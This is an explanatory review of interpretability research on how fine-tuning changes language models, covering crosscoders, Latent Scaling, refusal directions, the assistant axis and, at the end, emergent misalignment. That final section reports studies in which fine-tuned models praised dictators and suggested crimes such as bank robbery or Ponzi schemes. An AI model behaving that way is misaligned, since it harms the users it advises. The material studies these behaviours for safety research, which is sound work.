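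The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and activity $\alpha$. A single shared latent adds $\alpha(1+1)$ to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together add the same amount, $\alpha\cdot 1 + \alpha\cdot 1$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may learn the pair, and a researcher who looks at norms will then count one new concept and one lost concept although nothing has changed.

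Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 109 pairs in which the chat-only latent's chat direction and the base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some, the two latents were active on much of the same text, which is plain decoupling. In about 60%, they were mostly active on different text. These pairs look more like a concept that both models represent the same way but use in different places.

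To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{B}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{C}\|)$ and sets the others to zero, so that each input uses $k$ latents on average. With no penalty on a direction's length, a weak base direction can stay as long as it helps the reconstruction. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair takes up two of the $nk$ places, while a shared latent takes up one.

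BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-only latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0. This could exclude latents that represent real differences between the models. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active latents, which produced more chat-only latents. But decoupling also increased, and no more latents passed their test than before, so the bias apparently has some benefit.

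### Latent Scaling, with a worked example

Their test ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes the latent's *chat* direction $\mathbf{d}$ and measures how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent is active. For tokens $t = 1, \dots, n$, it looks for the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that fits those activations best:

$$\beta^{B} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta f_t\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{x}_t^{B}\|^2.$$

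Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_t f_t^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t^{B}) \;+\; \sum_t\|\mathbf{x}_t^{B}\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero then yields

$$\beta^{B} = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t^{B})}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_t f_t^2}.$$

In a simple example from Minder and colleagues, the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present with strength $\alpha$. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

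The same calculation on the chat model gives $\beta^{C}$, and the ratio $\nu = \beta^{B}/\beta^{C}$ compares the two models. A value near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a value near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. Because of superposition, even a new direction usually overlaps a little with old features, so its $\nu$ is unlikely to be exactly 0.

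To find out which mistake has occurred, they split the base activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses (the error), and fit the latent to each. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ is high when other latents already supply the concept to the base model, which indicates decoupling. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ is high when the concept is in the base model's error, which indicates shrinkage. For the error ratio, they first remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction, because otherwise a latent that reconstructs its concept well in the chat model would leave none of it in the chat model's error. A latent counts as chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2.

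In this invented example, a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction points the same way with length 0.06, so its relative norm is 0.97, well inside the chat-only range. The table gives the latent's activity on four tokens and how much of its direction each activation contains. In the chat model, this latent alone supplies the direction and reconstructs it perfectly.

| Token | Latent's activity | In the chat activation | In the base activation | In the base reconstruction | In the base activation without the other latents' share |
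|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| **Best-fitting β** | | **1** | **0.7** | **0.6** | **0.16** |

The squared activities sum to 10, and the numerator for the base activation is $2\times1.0 + 2\times2.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 7$, so $\beta^{B}$ is 0.7. All the chat model's coefficients are 1, so the overall ratio is also 0.7, the reconstruction ratio is 0.6 and the error ratio is 0.16. The latent passes the shrinkage test but fails the decoupling test. The base model contains 70% as much of the concept as the chat model does, and other latents reconstruct most of it.

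A real latent in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, active on ethical questions that call for a balanced answer, has much the same profile. Its relative norm is 0.964. Its error ratio is 0.197, just under the limit, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.590.

### How many latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, using about 200 million tokens, half from the web and half from chats. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. The two dictionaries looked very different when their latents were sorted by relative norm.

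| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Of the 3,176 latents labelled chat-only under L1, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, which the researchers take to mean the label is clearly false. Only one of the 134 labelled chat-only under BatchTopK did. The researchers also ran the comparison on two Llama models and on two chat or reasoning models that had received further, narrower training.

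| Models compared | Chat-only, L1 | Of these, false | Chat-only, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

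The figure of 134 depends on where the relative norm is cut off, so it shouldn't be read as the number of features that chat training gave Gemma. When the researchers counted latents by Latent Scaling instead, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 with both ratios below 0.2, 979 with both below 0.4 and 2,035 with both below 0.6. The L1 crosscoder had 13, 201 and 982. The BatchTopK count is higher at every threshold, but it grows almost sevenfold from the strictest to the loosest. The two criteria also select slightly different latents. One of the 134, which is active on personal questions to the model, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 and would be excluded at a threshold of 0.4.

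The zeros in the last two rows should be read with the same caution. No latent in the medical comparison reached a relative norm of 0.9, yet 13 had ratios below 0.2 and 55 had ratios below 0.4. Narrow training may produce changes too small to show up in the relative norm.

### Why exclusive latents are dense

A latent that really does belong to one model can still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared a small base model with its helpful version and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They could interpret some of the exclusive latents, but many were active in contexts with nothing obvious in common.

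They traced this to a shortage of latents. A latent shared by two models incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. If representing a feature in one model lowers the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, a latent exclusive to that model has a net benefit of 2, and a shared one has a net benefit of 4. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, shared features fill it first, and an exclusive latent is learned only if it covers several things at once.

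Synthetic data supported the explanation. When a dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, the exclusive latents were active more often. Dictionaries for real models are surely crowded too, since even the largest leave out many concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a related effect in their own synthetic data, where every type of crosscoder they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

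Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fixed this by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. These have the same direction in both models and incur only 10–20% of the normal penalty, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less dense and easier to interpret.

The exclusive latents were still about equally numerous in the two models. Scarcity doesn't explain this balance, because the number of exclusive latents in the synthetic data just described followed the true proportions. The balance isn't universal either. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) found about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B, going by norm alone. Minder and colleagues' crosscoders also have more chat-specific than base-specific latents, but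 part of that difference may come from the larger activations of Gemma's chat version, which lengthen its directions and raise every relative norm.

One of the base-specific latents is active where an assistant begins to answer, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that these latents could be outdated representations of dialogue that fine-tuning replaces. A reader of their post proposed that fine-tuning might instead make a feature active all the time, in which case the decoder's constant offset can absorb it and the crosscoder no longer needs a latent for it in the chat model. The concept would then look lost even though the chat model uses it constantly.

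### Dictionaries for one model, or for the difference

Latent Scaling works on any dictionary with directions and activations, so the crosscoder may not be needed. Dumas and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to find its chat-specific latents. They found many more than in the crosscoder, and these latents were interpretable and no denser than the shared ones. But such an SAE has to represent the whole chat model, most of which hasn't changed, and it easily hides an old feature that has gained an additional use.

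The same approach failed with an SAE trained on the base model and run on the chat model's activations. The latents that Latent Scaling marked as chat-specific could not be interpreted. Suggested reasons include interference from template tokens and an SAE that was too small or undertrained.

Their preferred alternative is a difference SAE, trained on $\mathbf{x}^{C}-\mathbf{x}^{B}$. The subtraction removes whatever the models share, so the dictionary describes only what changed. It too found many interpretable chat-specific latents, without the density problem. It explained 82% of the variance in its data, compared with 91% for the chat-model SAE, but its latents captured more of the change in behaviour.

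The three-dimensional toy model, in which danger has the direction $(1,0,0)$, shows which kinds of change a difference SAE can tell apart. For each kind of change, the table gives the difference between the activations and the Latent Scaling ratio for a latent that points along that difference.

| Change | Input | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is stronger | Fire report | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
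| Danger is re-triggered | Lock request | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Danger has turned | Fire report | (−0.4, 0, 1.2) | −1 |
| New direction | Lock request | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

Dumas and colleagues' limit of 0.3 rules out the strengthened feature but lets the other three through. The re-triggered feature and the new direction both score exactly 0. The difference $(2,0,0)$ lies along the old danger direction, but the difference SAE has no record of the old directions, so a researcher would have to look elsewhere for the match.

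The tied crosscoder, listed by Dumas and colleagues, addresses this problem more directly by letting the same latent activate differently in each model. In the toy model, a single danger latent could be active in both models on the fire report and only in the chat model on the lock request. A latent for the new direction would never be active in the base model. The method still needs training text that includes something like the fire report. It also needs the latent's two directions to represent the same concept, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that some shared latents in ordinary crosscoders have directions with low or even negative cosine similarity.

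Other designs aim to miss fewer exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance into latents for one model, latents for the other and shared latents, and fix the unused directions at zero. In synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false ones. They think this trade is a good one for a safety audit. However, the relative norm of an exclusive latent is no longer evidence that it is exclusive, because the researchers set that norm in advance.

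Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that aren't shared, and adds a loss term that trains those latents alone to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They tested it on ten model organisms, which are models that earlier researchers had trained to have a narrow behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found a latent that could steer the behaviour in all ten, while a crosscoder with designated shared latents found one in six.

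A tool built to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. By their formula, every relative norm among the latents meant to capture differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of those latents had a meaningful effect. This is a good control, and it would be reassuring to see it for every method. It rules out spurious differences, but a tool that passes could still describe a real difference incorrectly.

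### Different seeds, different latents

What an SAE learns depends on the random weights it starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set those weights. In one case, they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B, and only around 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active were less stable across seeds than those trained with an L1 penalty.

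Dependence on the random seed is a further reason not to compare separately trained SAEs for the base and chat models. A crosscoder avoids that comparison because both models use one dictionary. But the seed may still affect which concepts get a latent at all. Fixed-budget SAEs are unstable in this way, and BatchTopK is closely related to them, so it may share the problem. A list of 134 chat-only latents could therefore be one of many that different seeds would produce.

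Comparing the two independent crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B doesn't show how large this effect is. Minder and colleagues classed 265 of the 16,384 latents in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder (1.6%) as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. But the Kissane crosscoder was also smaller, used different web text and left out Gemma's chat template, which Kissane and colleagues found often breaks the base model. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Many of its chat-only latents had the same fault, showing shrinkage or decoupling, while some were clearly distinct. A proper check would be to train several crosscoders that differ only in their seed and keep the chat-only latents that recur.

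### Telling a new direction from a re-triggered one

Minder and colleagues concede that even a perfectly trained crosscoder would leave the main question open. A re-triggered feature still gets a chat-only latent that points in the old direction and passes Latent Scaling, as in the lock-request example.

Researchers can search the rest of the dictionary for the same direction. Many of the 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder look like re-triggering, since the two latents in each pair have nearly the same direction but are active on different text. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent with a relative norm below 0.6. They offer this as evidence against decoupling, but it also counts against the simplest kind of re-triggering, in which one old direction becomes active on new inputs. The old direction could still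 have turned by more than about 26 degrees, or the dictionary could lack a latent for it. A chat-only latent could also combine several old features, much as Galichin and colleagues rebuilt part of the refusal direction from 64 base latents.

A second test is to steer the earlier model with the direction found in the later one. Kassem and colleagues tried this with a Llama model trained on false documents to believe that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Before this training, the model rejected the claim, but it accepted the claim when the researchers added the recovered direction to its activations. Its later layers could evidently already respond to the direction. They also tested a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences. Here the direction already had a meaning in the earlier model, but a broader one. Steering that model on unrelated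 prompts made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to test whether a latent has the same effect in two unrelated models. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the latent's direction, steered both models, and had a language model score how similar the results were. Many of the latents with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder had nearly the same effect in both models. An extreme norm was therefore a poor guide to whether a latent was exclusive to one model in this setting too, at least for latents with a clear steering effect.

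Steering can still mislead, because directions overlap. Suppose the toy model's base version has the medicine feature $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and fine-tuning adds the new direction $(0,0,1)$. Adding twice the new direction to the base model also adds 1.6 along medicine, so the base model may start to write about medicine. Someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the base model already had the new direction.

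Steering also tests only whether later layers respond to a direction, not whether the base model ever produces it. To find out, researchers would have to search the base model's activations on far more varied text than the crosscoder was trained on. For each token, they would subtract what the known features contribute along the candidate direction, then check whether the tokens with the largest remainder share a meaning. They would repeat this with random directions to see how much apparent meaning turns up by chance. If the base model's top tokens for the candidate direction clearly express the concept, the feature is old and fine-tuning has re-triggered it. If they don't, the direction is more likely to be new, though the sample may lack the text that activates an old one.

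## Features of the assistant role and the chat template

Most of the 134 chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B are easy to interpret. They concern what the user is asking for, whether the model should answer, and what kind of thing the model is. They are good candidates for features that fine-tuning created, because a model that only continues web text would seem to have little use for some of these concepts. However, many of them are active mainly on tokens that almost never appeared in the base model's training data, which complicates this interpretation.

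### What the latents respond to

To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read texts that activated it at five strengths, guessed its meaning, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. The most useful tests are pairs of similar prompts. One latent reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it responds much more to questions about the model's own experiences than to fear in general. The table gives more pairs. Activity values are comparable within a row but not between rows.

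| Apparent meaning | Strongly activating prompt | Contrasting prompt | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 28% |
| Information the model lacks | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 39% |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) | 93% |
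| Requests for a summary | Summarise a text (100.6) | Critique the same text (16.7) | 50% |
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "I really don't like french people." (0) | 27% |
| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" (47.9) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 32% |

Other latents respond to jokes, requests to rephrase something, requests that leave out necessary information, and false statements by the user.

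Several latents are involved in refusal, with different triggers. Besides the two in the table, one responds to sensitive content in general. Its activation was between 42 and 65 on all four of the researchers' test prompts, including the harmless question "Should sex hurt?". Another reached 77 on one of the four prompts and 15 and 20 on two others, and was inactive on the last. A further latent is active after the model has refused. It reached 44.8 after the model declined to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after an invented exchange in which the model declined to say where Paris is, so it seems to respond to the refusal itself, whatever the request was.

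The researchers also steered the chat model with two of these latents while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent at its normal maximum, the model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent at five times its maximum, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then talked about making cheese. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the latents represent different reasons for refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) averaged over many harmful requests to find one refusal direction, so that direction probably mixes several such reasons.

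Some of these latents are more present in the base model than others. The latent about the model's own experiences has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 in the Latent Scaling test, which means that the base model's reconstructed activations contain 43% as much of its direction as the chat model's do. The ratio is 0.38 for missing information and 0.33 for one of two latents that respond to false statements. It is only 0.08 for requests for detail and 0.06 for the latent that follows a refusal, and both of these have more than 90% of their activations on template tokens. Latents with lower ratios, which look newer, tend to have a larger share of their activations on template tokens. Across the 15 latents that Minder and colleagues describe individually, the correlation between the ratio and this share is about −0.8. The researchers picked these 15 because they were interpretable, so the exact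 figure means little, but they saw the same tendency in the whole chat-only set.

### What a template token can collect

About 40% of the chat-only latents, or roughly 54 of the 134, are active mainly on template tokens, probably because a language model's calculation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. While the model is processing the word "recipe", for example, it can't yet use a later instruction to keep the answer to one sentence. The model can first use the whole request at the tokens that follow it. In Gemma's template, these are a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break. They are the same in every conversation, so they add almost no content, and the model can use them to collect what it needs for the answer.

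Attention heads do the collecting. In simplified form, a head at position $t$ adds

$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,M\mathbf{x}_s,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the activation at an earlier position $s$, $w_{ts}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to that position, and $M$ is a fixed matrix that determines what it copies and in which direction it writes the copy.

In the toy model where danger has the direction $(1,0,0)$, suppose a user pastes in the report about a house fire and asks for a headline. The word "fire" has the activation $(2,0,0)$ in both models. In the chat model, a head at the template token gives this word half of its attention and copies danger unchanged, which adds $(1,0,0)$ at the template token. In the base model, the same head ignores the word and adds nothing. A crosscoder will tend to learn a chat-only latent for the template token, and this latent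 will pass Latent Scaling because the base model has no danger at that position. However, both models already represent danger at the word "fire", in the same direction. Fine-tuning has only changed the head's attention, so that it copies this information to the template token.

Real latents are probably less simple than this. If the heads copied features unchanged, a chat-only latent on a template token would point the same way as the shared latent for the original word. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no such close matches, but the heads could still be copying features, because a head's matrix $M$ can change their direction. If $M$ mapped danger to $(0,0,1)$, the template token would contain old information along a different direction. That direction would be new only if the base model never used it, even for something like summarising a sentence at a full stop. So a latent on a template token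 can have a new place, a new direction or new information, and having one of these doesn't imply the others.

The chat model probably relies on these summaries. Minder and colleagues cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal depends on information gathered at the template tokens. In their own patching experiments, Minder and colleagues recovered much of the chat model's behaviour by inserting its activations only at these tokens. These results don't rule out that the base model could make similar summaries elsewhere.

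### The problem of unfamiliar tokens

A base model has had little or no training on the special markers in a chat template, so its activations there may be unlike any it produces on ordinary text. Suppose it represents a request for a detailed answer in a forum post, but not after an unfamiliar marker. The crosscoder would then attribute the feature to the chat model alone, even though the base model has it too and only lacks the ability to process the chat format.

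*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that the official Gemma template often breaks the base model, so both models were given conversations in plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. Using the template for the chat model only was considered, but the two models would then have read different tokens. A suspected drawback of plain text is that it hides chat-specific features that are most active on the template's special tokens.

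One of the latents that belonged mainly to the chat model is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins to answer. The template tokens would have been roughly there, so the chat model does something distinctive at that point even without them. The evidence is limited, because Kissane and colleagues inspected only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting. They also classified latents by the lengths of their directions under an L1 penalty, a method that often labels shared latents as chat-only.

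Minder and colleagues' work on Llama includes a better check. Some of Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model), so the researchers replaced them with ordinary text, using a double line break for one marker and four hash signs for two others. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B still found 97 chat-only latents, of which 84 were not clearly false, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain all such latents. The replacement doesn't remove the problem completely, because a base model has rarely seen hash signs used to separate speakers and the chat model wasn't trained on that format either.

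A stricter control would be to train the base model briefly on ordinary dialogue, such as film scripts and forum threads, with the template markers between speakers but no assistant. Latents that were no longer chat-only when the chat model was compared with this one would have come from the format, while the rest would have more to do with the assistant.

### Tool use and chatbots in a helpful-only model

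Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a different kind of fine-tuned model in their comparison, a small Claude-like model that was "helpful-only". This usually means that developers trained the model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The interpretable exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

Tool use is a plausible candidate for a feature that fine-tuning creates. To use a tool such as a search engine, the model has to write a request in a fixed format, stop, and continue from the result that another program inserts. Web text contains many function calls in computer code but few conversations in which one speaker pauses to call a program. The comparison doesn't show whether tool use required new directions, because the researchers chose the exclusive latents by the lengths of their directions and didn't check how much of each direction the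 base model's activations contain.

The chatbot latents are less convincing, because the base model also had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. In the work that introduced the crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues had already found a base-exclusive latent that is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. They suggested that fine-tuning adjusts such features. For instance, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. The crosscoder can then give each model its own latent, even though the fine-tuned model's feature developed from the base model's.

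Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also looked at shared latents whose directions in the two models have a low cosine similarity, which could be features that fine-tuning has rotated. Many were active on only a single token in a specific context, whereas the exclusive latents were often active in several unrelated contexts. This gives little reason to think that fine-tuning merely rotated broad features of the assistant role, but the crosscoder may have represented a strongly rotated feature as two exclusive latents.

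### Truthfulness carries over, refusal is less clear

A simpler method is to compute one direction in the base model and test whether it works in the fine-tuned model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with the base model Llama 3.1 8B and two models fine-tuned from it. Meta trained one of these, Instruct, for general use. The other, which they call SFT, was fine-tuned only to imitate the example conversations in the open dataset Tulu 3.

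To find a direction for truthfulness, they took simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They computed the direction on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The base model's direction separated true from false statements in Instruct's activations with 81–99% accuracy, depending on the set. Instruct's own direction achieved 82–99%, and the two differed by at most 4 percentage points on any set. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed Instruct's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using Instruct's own. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. The direction evidently survived fine-tuning, at least for short factual statements.

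The result was different for refusal. To find each model's refusal direction, the researchers subtracted its average activation on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the two fine-tuned models' directions. They then ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that began with a refusal.

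| Requests | Intervention | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful | Ablate the model's own direction | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful | Ablate the base model's direction | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless | None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless | Add the model's own direction | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | Add the base model's direction | 59% | 85% | 8% |

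Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. The results fit this conclusion well for the Instruct model but only partly for the SFT model. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, which shows that its later layers still respond to that direction.

The comparison also depends on how good the base direction is. Ablating it barely reduced the base model's own refusals, from 21% to 17%. A base model that rarely refuses may distinguish harmful from harmless requests mainly by their subject. If so, the experiment compares a direction for harmful subjects with one for refusing. The researchers also took each direction from the layer and token position where it worked best, and added it without adjusting its length. If the base direction came from a different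 layer or was shorter, that could explain some of its weak effect on Instruct.

Ablating SFT's refusal direction in Instruct reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless ones. SFT and Instruct were trained separately from the same base model on different data. If fine-tuning assigned refusal to an arbitrary unused direction, two separate runs would be unlikely to produce compatible ones. Something in the base model probably shaped both directions, either existing features or later layers that already turned a certain direction into a refusal. Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence for the second possibility from *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024), which showed that a refusal direction from a fine-tuned model also works in its base model.

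Stored facts show the opposite pattern. While the model judged a false statement, the researchers replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a matching true statement, to find which positions and layers could change the verdict. Those positions and layers were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. That may be right, but each inserted activation contains everything the model represents at that position, so the failures could also come from other information that the base model can't use.

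### The assistant axis

The assistant's overall character might also have a direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and pirate, and to answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over the answers for each role the model played well enough, and separately over the answers it gave as itself.

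When they looked for the main ways in which these averages differ, the largest component had roles like evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical or theatrical characters at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. The researchers define the assistant axis as

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_r,$$

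the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the $n$ roles that the model played fully. At the middle layer, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the largest component in all three models.

The axis affects whether the chat models present themselves as AIs. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

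Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis already exists before fine-tuning by giving the base model of Gemma 2 27B the answers written by the chat version and repeating the analysis. The three largest components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it reads the chat model's text, but not that it would produce an assistant by itself. They also report cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two models' averages for the same role, but the components are better evidence because averages over thousands of tokens are likely to be similar whatever the role.

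In the steering experiment, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations for each opening and steering strength. When the models were steered towards the assistant end, more of the speakers in the continuations were therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

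Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that it acquires further associations, such as being an AI, during fine-tuning. The first claim is well supported, since the base models' later layers responded sensibly to the axis. The second is more of a guess. The opening "My job is to" mostly suggests a human speaker, so a base model would seldom continue it as an AI even if it associated the axis with chatbots. An opening from a chatbot transcript would be a better test. Dumas and colleagues' hybrid models called themselves ChatGPT even though most of their layers came from the base model, so the idea of an AI assistant was at least available to the base model.

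### Which of these features are new

The truthfulness direction clearly predates fine-tuning, and the assistant axis mostly does too. A cosine of 0.93 means that the component closest to the axis turned by about 22 degrees. The chat model's later layers may also respond to the axis differently, for instance by producing "I am a language model" where the base model would have described a consultant. A dictionary trained at the axis's layer could miss such a change in how the model uses the direction.

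Refusal looks mainly re-triggered, meaning that fine-tuning has connected a combination of older features to many more requests. This would explain why the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to Instruct, while a direction from a fine-tuned model works in the base model. The combination may be new even if the features in it are older. The separate latents for harmful instructions and stereotypes fit this account, since distinguishing these subjects would be useful in a base model too, but nobody has established that their directions match those in the base model.

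The latents for personal questions, missing information and false statements are partly present in the base model. They activate largely on ordinary words, so unfamiliar tokens are less of a problem. Fine-tuning has probably strengthened or rotated existing features, but the ratio alone can't show which, because a feature that is half as strong in the base model and one that has rotated by 60 degrees both give 0.5.

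The best candidates for new directions are the latents on template tokens and perhaps those for tool use. The template latents have the lowest ratios and no close match among the shared latents, but the comparison with the base model is also least fair for them. To make it fairer, researchers could look for the same directions in the base model at the ends of plain-text requests, or in a base model that has learned to read the markers. If the directions for a detailed answer or a recent refusal didn't carry that information there either, that would be strong evidence that they are new.

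## Misaligned-persona features

The features of the assistant role come from long and varied fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell which training produced which feature. Emergent misalignment is a simpler case, because a short fine-tuning run on a few thousand bad examples can change a model's character. Researchers can reproduce much of that change by steering with a few directions that are active in ordinary text about villains, sarcasm and bad advice. There is good evidence that these directions affect behaviour. It is less clear whether fine-tuning also creates new ones, because the main search method can only find directions that existed before fine-tuning.

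### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, so the intention behind the examples seems to matter more than the code.

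Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers didn't cause it.

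To measure misalignment, each model was given 44 prompts, and a grading model counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the normal version, so the loss of refusal training does not fully explain emergent misalignment.

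### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o with pre-training text. They ran it on the chat model's activations before and after the bad-advice training, and calculated each latent's average increase over the 44 prompts,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

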